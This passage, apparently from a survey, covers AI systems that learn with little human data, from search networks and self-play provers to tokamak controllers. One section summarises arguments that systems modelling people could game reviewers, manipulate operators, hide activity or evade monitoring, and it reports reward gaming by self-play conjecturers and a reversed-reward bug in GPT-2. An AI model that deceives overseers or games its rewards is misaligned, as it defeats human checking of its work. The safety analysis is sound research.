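AlphaEvolve beat PatternBoost every time, but on the triangle problem it had human guidance based on PatternBoost's best grids. People studied those grids and advised AlphaEvolve to look for near-symmetrical arrangements with most points close to the edge. On the sphere problem, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* attributes the gain to AlphaEvolve trying thousands of unusual local search methods. In PatternBoost, a person writes the local search method by hand, so the language model replaced human design work more than it replaced the small network.

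Axplorer has since matched the best known results for the 64 × 64 grid and for spheres with sides from 7 to 11, so AlphaEvolve's lead on those problems didn't last. However, Axplorer's developers describe their result on the 100 × 100 grid only as competitive.

*Flow-based Extremal Mathematical Structure Discovery* (Bérczi, Hashemi and Klüver, 2026) describes a network with about 2 million parameters, trained to arrange points and circles. For 32 circles in a unit square, the radii in its arrangement add up to 2.9393, compared with at least 2.937 reported for AlphaEvolve. For 26 circles, the sums are 2.6358 and at least 2.635, which could be a tie after rounding. But the local search that produced the network's training data had already found the 26-circle arrangement. The network mainly made near-record arrangements more common.

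The most controlled test so far is *RadonBench* (Xu, De Loera and colleagues, 2026), which scores five methods on one open problem with the same verifier. The task is to find 11 points with whole-number coordinates in three-dimensional space. However the points are split into two groups, the solid shapes spanned by the groups must not share a point with whole-number coordinates. Sets of 10 such points exist, but nobody knows whether a set of 11 does. The score counts the shared points that can occur, and a score of zero is a success.

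| Method | Human text in training | Fewest shared points with 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy local search | No learning | 1 |
| AlphaEvolve-style program search | Yes | 1 |
| AlphaZero-style search | None | 2 |
| Trying every position for one extra point | No learning | 2 |
| PatternBoost | None | Stopped at 10 valid points |

No method solved the problem, and the scores were the same on the four-dimensional version, with 21 points. A plain local search did as well as the language model. The language model began with 16 valid sets of 10 points, whereas PatternBoost and the AlphaZero-style system built theirs from scratch. Xu and colleagues didn't match the methods' computing budgets or search areas, so the scores can't be used to rank the methods.

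Charton gives one reason to keep using small networks: language models have "a strong bias towards past research". A network trained only on candidate solutions has no past research to imitate, but its search can also narrow. Axplorer sometimes ends up generating copies of a single graph and then stops learning.

### Networks that learn from an equation

Another type of network learns directly from an equation, without candidate solutions. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), while the Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity. Mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the velocity changes infinitely sharply from one place to the next.

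*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Google DeepMind and university mathematicians, describes a search for singularities that form only if the starting flow is exactly right. The smallest disturbance prevents them, so ordinary simulations tend to miss them. Mathematicians expect any singularity in the Euler or Navier–Stokes equations to be of this kind when the flow has no walls.

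The team assumed that the flow keeps the same shape as it approaches the singularity at time $t = 1$, while shrinking and growing steeper:

$$\phi(x,t) = (1-t)^{k}\,\Phi(y), \qquad y = \frac{x}{(1-t)^{1+\lambda}}$$

Here $\phi$ is a quantity such as velocity, $\Phi$ is the fixed shape, $\lambda$ sets how fast the flow shrinks, and $k$ depends on $\lambda$. Substituting this into the original equation removes time from it. Burgers' equation, a simple one-dimensional model of a fluid, turns into

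$$-\lambda\, U + \bigl((1+\lambda)\,y + U\bigr)\frac{dU}{dy} = 0$$

where $U$ is the shape of the velocity. Apart from straight lines, it has smooth solutions for all $y$ only when $\lambda$ is 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on. The harder fluid equations also seem to allow only isolated values of $\lambda$, with smaller values for less stable singularities. The task is to find an allowed value together with its shape.

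A neural network represents the shape. It takes a position $y$ as input and outputs the value of $\hat\Phi$ there. A program substitutes this output into the equation, and whatever is left over where there should be zero is the residual, $\mathcal{R}$. Leaving out weights, the main term of the training loss is the average squared residual over $N$ positions:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\bigl[\mathcal{R}(\hat\Phi(y),\lambda)\bigr]^2$$

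Further terms keep the residual from spiking between these positions and rule out the useless solution that is zero everywhere. The training uses no recorded flows, so the equation has the same role as the rules of Go in AlphaZero. It provides more information than a game result, because it gives an error at every point and a direction in which to reduce it.

The table lists the largest residual anywhere on a dense grid of test points.

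| Equation | Solutions | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos, a one-dimensional model | Stable and first unstable | about $10^{-13}$ |
| The same | Second unstable | about $10^{-7}$ |
| Flow through a porous material | Stable and three unstable | $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| Boussinesq, closely related to Euler flow inside a cylinder | Stable and three unstable | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |

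An earlier network had reached errors of about $10^{-3}$ for Boussinesq. A residual of $10^{-13}$ is close to the limit of standard double-precision arithmetic. The networks have at most tens of thousands of parameters, so the team could use an optimiser that relies on detailed information about the curvature of the loss function. This optimiser reached $10^{-8}$ in about three hours on one GPU. For some solutions, a second network then learned the first one's remaining error.

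A small residual is strong evidence but not a proof, since there may be no exact solution near the approximate one. To show that an exact solution exists, mathematicians use computer-assisted proofs that track every rounding error. *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations* (2026) recounts that a network first found the stable Boussinesq profile and that such a proof later confirmed it. The paper also computes that profile with an adaptive numerical method, so a network is not the only way to find it.

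People supplied a great deal of mathematics. They chose the equations, the fixed-shape assumption, the solution's symmetries and the rate at which it fades at large distances, and built these into the network. When early runs showed that the solutions vanished faster than expected near the centre, the team added that too. They also checked that the $n$-th unstable solution had exactly $n$ directions in which a disturbance grows, and fitted a formula to the values of $\lambda$ to suggest where to look for the next ones.

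Wang and colleagues named flows without walls as the main remaining challenge. A year later, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, used a network of this type to find an approximate singular solution for such a flow. They reduced the question of its stability to a long but finite list of estimates, which they have not finished.

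General models were the first to reach the field's most famous goal, with the Navier–Stokes result of September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the proof as a written paper and in Lean. In November, Tristan Buckmaster, a co-author of the 2025 paper, and the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge posted a paper on the version in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that AI helped throughout and that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released the numerical calculation on which the proof depends.

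### Controllers trained in a simulator

Some scientific problems need a controller that reacts in real time. One is running a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, as a step towards fusion power. The control system must constantly adjust the magnetic coils because instabilities can grow within milliseconds.

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes controllers for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The controllers learned by reinforcement learning in NSFsim, a program that simulates how the plasma responds to the coils. They take raw readings from magnetic sensors and output commands. After training, they worked on the real machine, including in its high-performance mode.

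DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center had already done this on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports improvements to their earlier controllers that made the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurate in simulation and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less. Experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

Physicists and engineers decide what shape and current the plasma should have, design the reward and write the simulator. The simulator only approximates the machine, whereas the rules of Go are exact, so a controller that succeeds in training may still fail on the device. Measurements can also enter training through the simulator. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites recent work on a controller for another machine, EXL-50U, whose simulated training environment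 researchers had calibrated against experiments.

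## Attempts to learn mathematics or general skills from nothing

The small networks that search for graphs or fluid solutions need no human data, but people choose every problem they work on. AlphaProof also relied on people for its problems, practising on about a million that they had written. Several research groups have tried to build systems that set their own exercises, much as AlphaZero does when it plays itself. They describe this as learning "from axioms", "from scratch" or with "zero data", but the amount of human input varies widely between these projects.

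### Minimo: inventing theorems from axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that invents its own theorems and tries to prove them. It starts with a randomly initialised transformer and the axioms of one subject. The team tried it on propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), whole-number arithmetic, and group theory.

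An untrained network would write gibberish, so Minimo limits it at each step to symbols that could still lead to a well-formed conjecture. Minimo then tries to prove the conjecture using a tree search guided by the same network. At first it proves only 10–20% of its conjectures, because the rest are false or too hard.

Minimo also learns from failed proof searches. It might conjecture that 2 + 1 = 0 and fail to prove it, but derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. The program then relabels that derivation as a proof of 2 + 1 = 3 and trains on it. One search can yield hundreds of true statements this way. When the team switched relabelling off, Minimo ended up proposing only easy conjectures in all three subjects.

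Minimo also learns to write conjectures of a requested difficulty. It treats a theorem as hard if the current network would have been unlikely to produce its proof, so the standard rises as the network improves. The team ran five rounds of 200 conjectures each and tested Minimo on 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and on ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to use Lean. Its success rate on both rose with training, although it was not trained on these problems. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all whole numbers, which requires induction on the right variable.

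Minimo's main weakness is that it can't reuse what it has proved. Every proof starts again from the axioms, so the easiest way to make a conjecture harder is to make it longer. In the last round on group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if $e = (g^{-1})^2$, then

$$e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$$

Here $e$ is the identity element, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The proof takes nine steps, but the theorem is a complicated way of writing $e = e$.

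### A prover that builds its own library

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) address this weakness in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*. Their agent works in propositional logic and turns some of its theorems into lemmas, which it can then use in a single step. It begins with three axioms, in which A, B and C can stand for any statement, → means "implies" and ¬ means "not":

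$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Axiom 1:}\quad & A\to(B\to A)\\
\text{Axiom 2:}\quad & (A\to(B\to C))\to((A\to B)\to(A\to C))\\
\text{Axiom 3:}\quad & (\neg A\to\neg B)\to(B\to A)
\end{aligned}
$$

The only rule of inference is modus ponens, which derives Y from X and X → Y. Every valid statement of propositional logic has a proof in this system, but the proofs can be long and hard to find.

The agent builds proofs on a stack, a list in which it adds and removes items only at the top. It can put an axiom on the stack or apply modus ponens, which takes the top two formulas and replaces them with the conclusion. A proof of A → A, that every statement implies itself, takes five actions:

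| Action | Stack afterwards, top formula last |
|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | $A\to(B\to A)$ |
| Axiom 1 | $A\to(B\to A)$; $A\to(B\to A)$ |
| Axiom 2 | $A\to(B\to A)$; $A\to(B\to A)$; $(A\to(B\to C))\to((A\to B)\to(A\to C))$ |
| Modus ponens | $A\to(B\to A)$; $(A\to B)\to(A\to A)$ |
| Modus ponens | $A\to A$ |

In the fourth action, the program matches the condition of Axiom 2 with the copy of Axiom 1 below it, which works if C stands for A. In the fifth, it matches A → B with the remaining copy of Axiom 1. This works because the letters are placeholders, so B can stand for a whole implication ending in A.

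Whenever the stack holds a single formula, the agent has proved that formula. The program saves the theorem as a future goal and trains the network to repeat the actions that led to it. The agent can therefore learn even from attempts that miss their goal, as in Minimo.

After each generation of training, the program picks lemmas in two steps. First it discards any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, (A → B) → (A → B) goes because it is A → A with A → B in place of A. Then it favours theorems that the agent has found but struggles to prove again. If the agent tried to prove a theorem $n$ times and succeeded $m$ times, the estimate of its success rate is

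$$\hat{p} = \frac{m+1}{n+2}$$

and the theorems with the lowest values become lemmas. The added numbers stop the program from reading too much into a few failures. A theorem that failed once scores 1/3, while one that failed 20 times scores 1/22.

Each attempt is limited to seven actions, enough for four axioms and three uses of modus ponens. Once a lemma is in the library, the agent can put it on the stack in one action, however long the lemma's proof was, so it can prove theorems that would take more than seven actions from the axioms alone. Over six generations the library grew to 38 lemmas.

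The agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including nine (30%) of 30 problems from Kleene's textbook. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting proved about 23% of these problems without lemmas. The agent's higher score doesn't show that it is better at logic, because it made about 1.2 million attempts and got credit for any benchmark theorem it came across, while GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem.

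The lemmas themselves are a more interesting result, because GPT-4o and the GPT-5 models solved more of the problems when their prompts included them. With them, GPT-5 proved A → (¬A → B), which it had failed to do alone. One of the lemmas it used was ¬A → (A → B), the familiar principle that anything follows from a contradiction. The other was

$$(A\to(B\to C))\to(D\to((A\to B)\to(A\to C)))$$

This is Axiom 2 with an irrelevant assumption D in the middle, and a person would probably not have thought it worth recording.

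The agent built by Ota and colleagues comes close to learning mathematics without human data, since people supplied only the logic and the program's design. But propositional logic can't refer to numbers or express "for every number", and a computer can decide whether any propositional formula is valid by trying every combination of true and false for its variables. The agent's task was to find proofs in a particular system, and nobody has shown that its method works for subjects where it is hard to determine whether a statement is true.

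### Learning induction "from scratch"

Gauthier and Urban (2025), in *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, worked on arithmetic, but their problems came indirectly from people. Each problem is to prove that two programs compute the same sequence of whole numbers. For example, one program might add up the numbers from 1 to $x$, while the other calculates $(x^2+x)/2$.

Such a proof usually needs induction, and the hard part is choosing what to prove by induction. Here the right statement is that the first program's total after $x$ steps is $(x^2+x)/2$. This is true for 0, and adding $x+1$ to the formula for $x$ gives the formula for $x+1$.

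A brute-force program produced the first statements to try, and Z3, an existing prover, tested each for a fifth of a second. A neural network then learned from the successes and proposed new statements, and the loop repeated. The system solved 5,565 of 16,197 problems, compared with 2,265 for three standard provers given a minute per problem. Induction methods with hand-written heuristics together solved 5,079, so the learned approach was modestly ahead.

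The network trained on no human proofs, so "from scratch" describes its training fairly. But the sequences came from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which people have compiled over decades, and Gauthier and Urban designed the language in which the network writes its statements. The two programs for each sequence came from an earlier self-taught system.

### Why self-play provers drift towards pointless theorems

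The rules of Go define the goal of the game, but a prover that sets its own problems needs some way of telling which ones are worth solving. Rewarding difficulty alone encourages it to make simple problems look complicated, as in Minimo's long-winded group theorem.

The problem also affects provers built on language models. In 2025 Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma presented STP, in which a conjecturer proposes theorems that the prover can only just prove. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), the conjecturer's proposals tended to cluster on a few topics even when it started from varied theorems.

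Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this drift over a much longer run in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They took DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model already trained to write Lean proofs, and gave it 3,323 problems translated from human mathematics. For each unsolved problem, one copy of the model wrote an easier, related problem, and another copy tried to solve both. The conjecturer's reward was

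$$R = (1-s)\,g$$

where $s$ is the share of the prover's attempts that succeeded. The reward was zero if no attempt succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30%. The other factor, $g$, came from a third copy of the model, the Guide, which rated how relevant and how cleanly stated the new problem was.

Without the Guide, the conjecturer learned to write long conclusions made of statements joined by "or". Such conclusions appeared in under 10% of the original problems but in more than 80% of the ones it wrote, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. These problems gave the prover plenty of practice, but they helped less with the problems it was supposed to solve. The team estimated that the full system would eventually solve 67.1% of the original problems, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. This 1.6-point difference is small, given that the estimates varied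 by about 1.1 points.

Removing the human problems from the conjecturer's prompt hurt results more. The conjecturer still produced many difficult theorems, but the prover then did no better than with ordinary RL on the original problems. The Guide's standards also came partly from people. The team read the problems it let through and rewrote its instructions until it penalised the flaws they found.

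Chen and Li (2026) analyse the same problem mathematically in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They treat all theorems as points in a network and link two if every prover of a given type would succeed on them about equally often. The conjecturer moves at random from a theorem the prover knows to a neighbouring one, and the prover trains on that new theorem.

They prove that the number of known theorems grows exponentially if the network is well connected and the prover learns each batch well enough. For a simple random walk, well connected means that there is a constant $\kappa$ such that every finite set $A$ of theorems satisfies

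$$\kappa\,|\partial A| \ge \deg(A)$$

Here $|\partial A|$ is the number of links leading out of the set, and $\deg(A)$ is the sum of its members' link counts. If theorems lay along a single line, a run of a thousand known theorems would have only two links leading out, so the condition would fail and growth would be slow. It is an assumption that real mathematics satisfies the condition.

Exponential growth alone isn't worth much, because a prover could achieve it with ever longer sums. Chen and Li therefore also measure diversity. Two provers might each know six theorems, but if one knows theorems from two distant areas, it can reach more new ones in a few steps. Their measure starts a random walk from the training theorems and checks how widely it has spread after $\tau$ steps:

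$$\mathrm{Div}_\tau = \frac{1}{\sum_x q_\tau(x)^2/\pi(x)}$$

where $q_\tau(x)$ is the probability of ending at theorem $x$ and $\pi(x)$ is a weight, which for a simple random walk is the number of links $x$ has. If all the weights were 1 and the walk were equally likely to end at any of 50 theorems, the measure would be 50. A conjecturer that increases this number spreads its effort across more kinds of theorem.

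This would discourage a conjecturer from producing repeated variations on one idea, but a collection of trivial facts from many areas could still score highly. Mathematicians judge a theorem's importance partly by what it helps to explain or prove. In the systems above, the closest equivalent is Ota and colleagues' choice of lemmas.

### "Zero data" with a pretrained model

Other researchers use "zero data" to describe a system that starts from a language model trained on human text. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models on programming exercises that the models set for themselves.

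Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. The model has to work out the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that matches several examples. Python runs each program, so the answers are reliable without a person checking them. As in Bailey and colleagues' system, the reward for setting an exercise is highest when the model only occasionally solves it, and zero when it always or never does.

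The only exercise people supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say that the loop could have started without it. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.4 on average across standard coding and mathematics tests, up from 40.2. The best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected scored 48.6. The results depended heavily on which model the team started with:

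| Starting model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The same procedure raised one model's score by 3.2 points and another's by 13.2, and both models had most of their final score before self-play began. "Zero data" here means that the later RL stage used no tasks or answers collected by people, which saves the considerable expense of collecting them. But the models had already learned to program and do mathematics from human text, and that text amounts to far more human data than AlphaGo used.

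*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* uses "data-free" in a similar sense. Its method was tested on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow people's instructions. Dong and Ma's STP also started from a pretrained model. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), STP's prover practised on existing theorems as well as its own conjectures.

### Learning to predict from random programs

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attempt to teach a network something more general than logic, starting from random parameters. It examines whether the network can get better at predicting English text, music or photographs without training on any of them.

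The system used two transformers, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the learner tries to predict each byte of the output from the bytes before it. The programming language has eight basic instructions and can in principle express any computation. For example, the program `+[.++]` sets a counter to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

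The team first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by printing random bytes. The final reward measures whether an output would push the learner's parameters along the path they have been following:

$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla L(y),\; P\odot(\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{now}})\right\rangle\right|$$

$\nabla L(y)$ describes how training on the output $y$ would change the learner's parameters, $\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{now}}$ is the difference between the parameters halfway through the training so far and the parameters now, and $P$ rescales each parameter. Training on something already learned would change the parameters very little, and training on random noise would change them in directions unrelated to the learner's progress. Both get little reward, so the generator concentrates on patterns the learner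 is partway through learning.

The generator found programs for the Fibonacci numbers, powers of 3 and cubic sequences within about 500 rounds. A run of 164 million randomly written programs produced arithmetic sequences but none of the other three. The learner could do simple tasks, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, after seeing a few examples and without further training.

The table shows how well learners with 1 million parameters predicted real data, in bits per byte. Random guessing scores 8, and perfect prediction scores 0.

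| Data | Trained on random programs | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Formal proofs | 7.39 | 3.38 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |

The learner clearly gained something from self-play that carries over to real data, but 5.34 bits is a poor score for text. A table of English character frequencies would get about 4.5 bits, and large language models trained on text get around one. Larger self-play models did better, but none had more than 25 million parameters. Hand-designed synthetic data from random grammars also beat self-play on text and code, but did much worse on images and sound.

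The team's main claim is about how the loss falls as computation $C$ grows:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

For web text $b$ was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about a quarter of the loss above the floor $E$. Published values of $b$ for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. The larger exponent means that self-play's loss approaches its floor faster, but that floor is higher, so self-play isn't necessarily a better way to learn English.

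Cowsik and colleagues explain the floor by dividing what a model learns into universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, and contingent information, such as the spelling of English words. In their account, the loss of a model of size $N$ is a floor plus three terms:

$$L = E + k_1 N^{-\alpha} + k_2\,D_{\text{con}}^{-\beta} + k_3\,D_{\text{uni}}^{-\gamma}$$

Here $D_{\text{con}}$ is the amount of contingent information in the training data, $D_{\text{uni}}$ is the amount of universal structure, and $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are constants. Self-play can increase $D_{\text{uni}}$ indefinitely but leaves $D_{\text{con}}$ fixed, because a model cannot learn contingent facts, such as which city is the capital of France, from generated programs. The term with $k_2$ therefore never shrinks.

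People had a small influence on the system. The team adjusted training settings based on the loss on web text and DNA, and added ten shortcuts to the programming language based on patterns common in human-written programs.

This kind of self-play may be most useful as preparation for ordinary training. A 24-million-parameter network first trained by self-play needed 320 million tokens of sound recordings to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that started from random parameters. By the end, the difference in their losses had shrunk considerably. Peter Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) had already shown that pretraining on randomly computed data can help with later tasks, though its generator did not adapt to the learner.

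### The Era of Experience and Ineffable Intelligence

A system can't work out contingent facts from programs alone, but it could learn them by acting in the world. David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the 2025 essay that cited AlphaProof as an early example. They argued that human data was approaching its limits in mathematics, coding and science, and that agents would learn more from interacting with their surroundings over long periods.

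Silver and Sutton proposed rewarding an agent for measured results rather than a person's judgment of its actions. An agent asked to improve someone's fitness might learn from their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. They argued that an agent rewarded for pleasing human judges can't discover strategies the judges fail to appreciate. They also warned that a system trained to reason like people inherits the mistaken beliefs of its time and needs to test its ideas against the world to correct them.

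Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to build a system that learns from its own experience instead of human data. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. AlphaZero is a strong precedent for this approach.

The precedent may not extend that far, for several reasons. AlphaGo Zero needed more than a trillion simulated moves, and an agent that waits weeks to see whether someone's fitness has improved can't collect experience nearly that fast. A simulator would be faster, but somebody has to write it, and the agent would learn the simulator's errors. People would also still decide what the rewards measure. In mathematics, checking a proof is exact and takes little compute, so the hard part is choosing what to prove. Bailey and colleagues' prover gained nothing from self-play when its conjecturer had no human-written problems to aim at.

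A learner that starts from nothing must also compete with models that, like AlphaProof, learn first from human text and then from experience. Cowsik and colleagues started from random parameters to keep their experiment clean, and see no practical reason for self-play to start that way. They suggest that self-play could instead extend models already trained on natural data.

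## Whether science-only systems avoid modelling people

Silver wants AI to learn without human data so that it can discover more, while some safety researchers hope such a system would be worse at deceiving people. Kumar and Garrabrant make the safety argument in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most kinds of work, but parts of the argument also apply to today's narrower scientific systems.

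### Checking a system that knows what people like

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AGI that designs a public transport network for a new city. The engineers aren't sure it is safe, so they first run it on data from invented cities, some deliberately strange. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The engineers must then decide whether to trust the system with the real city.

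Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer should depend partly on whether the system models people. Engineers reviewing a transport design for a city can only judge whether it looks good to them. If the system has learned about transport but not about its reviewers, a design that looks good is probably good. If it has also learned what reviewers approve of, the design may match their preferences better than the city's needs.

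Bayes' theorem shows how much this can matter:

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{looks good}) = \frac{P(\text{looks good}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})}{P(\text{looks good})}$$

Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones look good to reviewers. A design that passes review is then good 90% of the time. If the system has learned how to please reviewers and 60% of its bad designs look good, a design that passes review is good only 60% of the time.

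Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A student's score shows what they know if they studied the subject, but mostly shows skill at passing exams if they only practised on past papers.

Even if a system knows nothing about people, many rounds of rejecting its flawed designs and revising it may leave engineers with a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when the engineers revise the system and not throughout its training.

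A program, instead of a human reviewer, checks the answers of many scientific systems. Knowing about people wouldn't help AlphaTensor, AlphaProof, or Gemini in AlphaProof Nexus get a wrong answer accepted.

A good verifier can independently check a system's work even when the system knows a lot about people. The argument for keeping a system ignorant of people is stronger where people still judge its work, for example when they decide whether thousands of lines of AI-written definitions match what mathematicians mean.

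### Bugs in a system that knows about people

Knowledge of people can also make a programming mistake more harmful. If an error flipped the sign of the reward for AlphaTensor, which has no such knowledge, the system would look for slow ways to multiply matrices, and this would hurt nobody.

In 2019, while OpenAI was fine-tuning its language model GPT-2 on human ratings, a bug reversed the reward, so the model learned to write text that people would rate poorly. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The bug also reversed a second term in the training objective, which kept the text fluent. The output was so bad because the ratings contained accurate information about what people didn't want.

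Kumar and Garrabrant describe two other dangers. A system that can predict people's mistakes will find it easier to hide its activity, break into secure computers or manipulate its operators. And if a system cares about human values, outsiders can try to control it by threatening the things it cares about.

They also mention that a detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". Finally, because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though they think human modelling raises this risk only slightly.

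### Difficulties with leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system without human models is hard to put to good use. A superhuman theorem prover doesn't produce a better future by itself, because somebody has to decide which theorems matter and what to do with them. AlphaFold largely avoids this difficulty because biologists already knew what they wanted protein structures for.

Specifying the task is hard too. An objective for a transport network might include cost and journey time but omit noise or the effect of a railway dividing a neighbourhood. Unless a system models people and can guess what its users meant, they have to give it a complete objective. Even AlphaEvolve's expert users needed months to refine their goals for technical problems.

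Almost any task also contains some information about people, though the amount varies widely. A transport problem has to account for passengers. TensorGame reveals little more than that people want to multiply matrices, while AlphaProof's million problems show which questions people find interesting and how they like to pose them.

The last difficulty is that systems that avoid modelling people may be less competitive. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that modelling people may be the best way to perform well at some tasks, because it may amount to copying useful parts of human thinking. General language models have overtaken specialised provers in mathematics since 2019, which supports this. The evidence is weaker for protein structure, where human language contains much less of the relevant information.

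### What people can oversee

By his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant thought the main advantage of avoiding human models was that it would make a system's thinking easier to monitor. Engineers who could partly see inside a system might be able to tell whether it was reasoning about physics or about people, and could stop it from reasoning about people at all. If its work required a model of people, they would have to distinguish honest uses of that model from manipulation, and Garrabrant was very pessimistic that they could.

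Shah agreed that such a system would be harder to oversee, but was more optimistic that people could do it. He also pointed out that leaving out human data means giving up much of the oversight people could provide during training, because a system that learns from people's judgements of its steps also learns about people.

A developer who wants to keep that information out must therefore train mainly on results, and then has little influence over how the system reasons. Garrabrant compared this training to running an evolution, and accepted that it could produce a system that works in an alien way. He considered this a different kind of risk from manipulation, and wasn't sure which was worse.

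For a physics system, Shah guessed that feedback on steps would add about ten times as much information about people, though he said he had made the number up. For a sales or marketing system, he thought it would make almost no difference, because those tasks already require a model of people.

Lean is a partial exception to Shah's point, because it checks every tactic without human judgement. But it checks only whether a step is valid, so developers can't use it to determine whether a system is pursuing the goal they intended.

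Shah thought a science-only system that was only somewhat more intelligent than people would probably be safer, because betraying people successfully requires understanding them. He was more worried about a far more intelligent one. If it had goals, it would probably want resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It might learn about them very quickly.

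An audience member raised the related problem that a system with a general understanding of agents might attack whoever was running it without knowing they were human. Garrabrant agreed that this was already scary, though less so than a system with a detailed model of people.

Neither Garrabrant nor Shah thought the science-only approach was likely to succeed. Garrabrant wanted researchers to explore it because he was dissatisfied with every other option too, while Shah preferred to improve human oversight. Shah also expected that learning from people how to reason would usually be the best approach, because it would be much easier than discovering how to reason from scratch. The later switch from AlphaProof to systems built around Gemini fits his prediction.

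### What advocates of tool AI mean

Other people have cited scientific or game-playing systems as examples of safe "tool AI", but they mean different things by the term. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to "close the gates" to AGI and build tool AI instead. He judges systems by how autonomous, general and capable they are, so AlphaGo's training on human games doesn't count against it. He also accepts general systems that answer questions without acting on their own, which would allow many language models trained on human text.

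Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, made a similar case in a November 2024 talk. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". The Future of Life Institute presented tool AI as a way to get the specific benefits of advanced AI without the catastrophic risks.

When a reader asked Tegmark whether tool AI was safer, he replied that he had defined it "specifically as controllable". The reader objected that even an independent agent would then count as a tool if someone could control it. EA Forum's *Tool AI* gives the more usual definition, an AI that "resembles a tool rather than an agent".

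None of these definitions requires a system to learn without human data. Shah came closer to that idea in 2021, when Garrabrant wondered whether AI could do superhuman scientific work without people in the process. Shah said it almost certainly could, and gave AlphaFold as an example. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that people had measured, so it shows only that a system can do such work without modelling people.

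Learning without human data, doing one narrow task and not being an agent are separate properties, which existing systems combine in different ways:

| System | Human data in training | Narrow task | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None | Yes | Only within a board game |
| AlphaFold 2 | Measured structures and sequences | Yes | No |
| AlphaProof | Text, proofs and problems | Yes | Only within Lean |
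| Tokamak controllers trained in a simulator | Little or none | Yes | Yes, on a real machine |
| GPT-3 | Web pages and books | No | No |

The tokamak controllers learned without human text, yet they are the only systems in the table that act on physical equipment. Their narrow task limits what they can do far more than their lack of human data does. No existing system shows how safe a broadly capable AI trained without human data would be. Cowsik and colleagues' self-taught predictor is fairly general but far too weak to serve as a test.

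### Filtering knowledge out of training text

A developer could also start with ordinary text and remove whatever the system shouldn't know. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched the documents for terms that appear in papers on dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.

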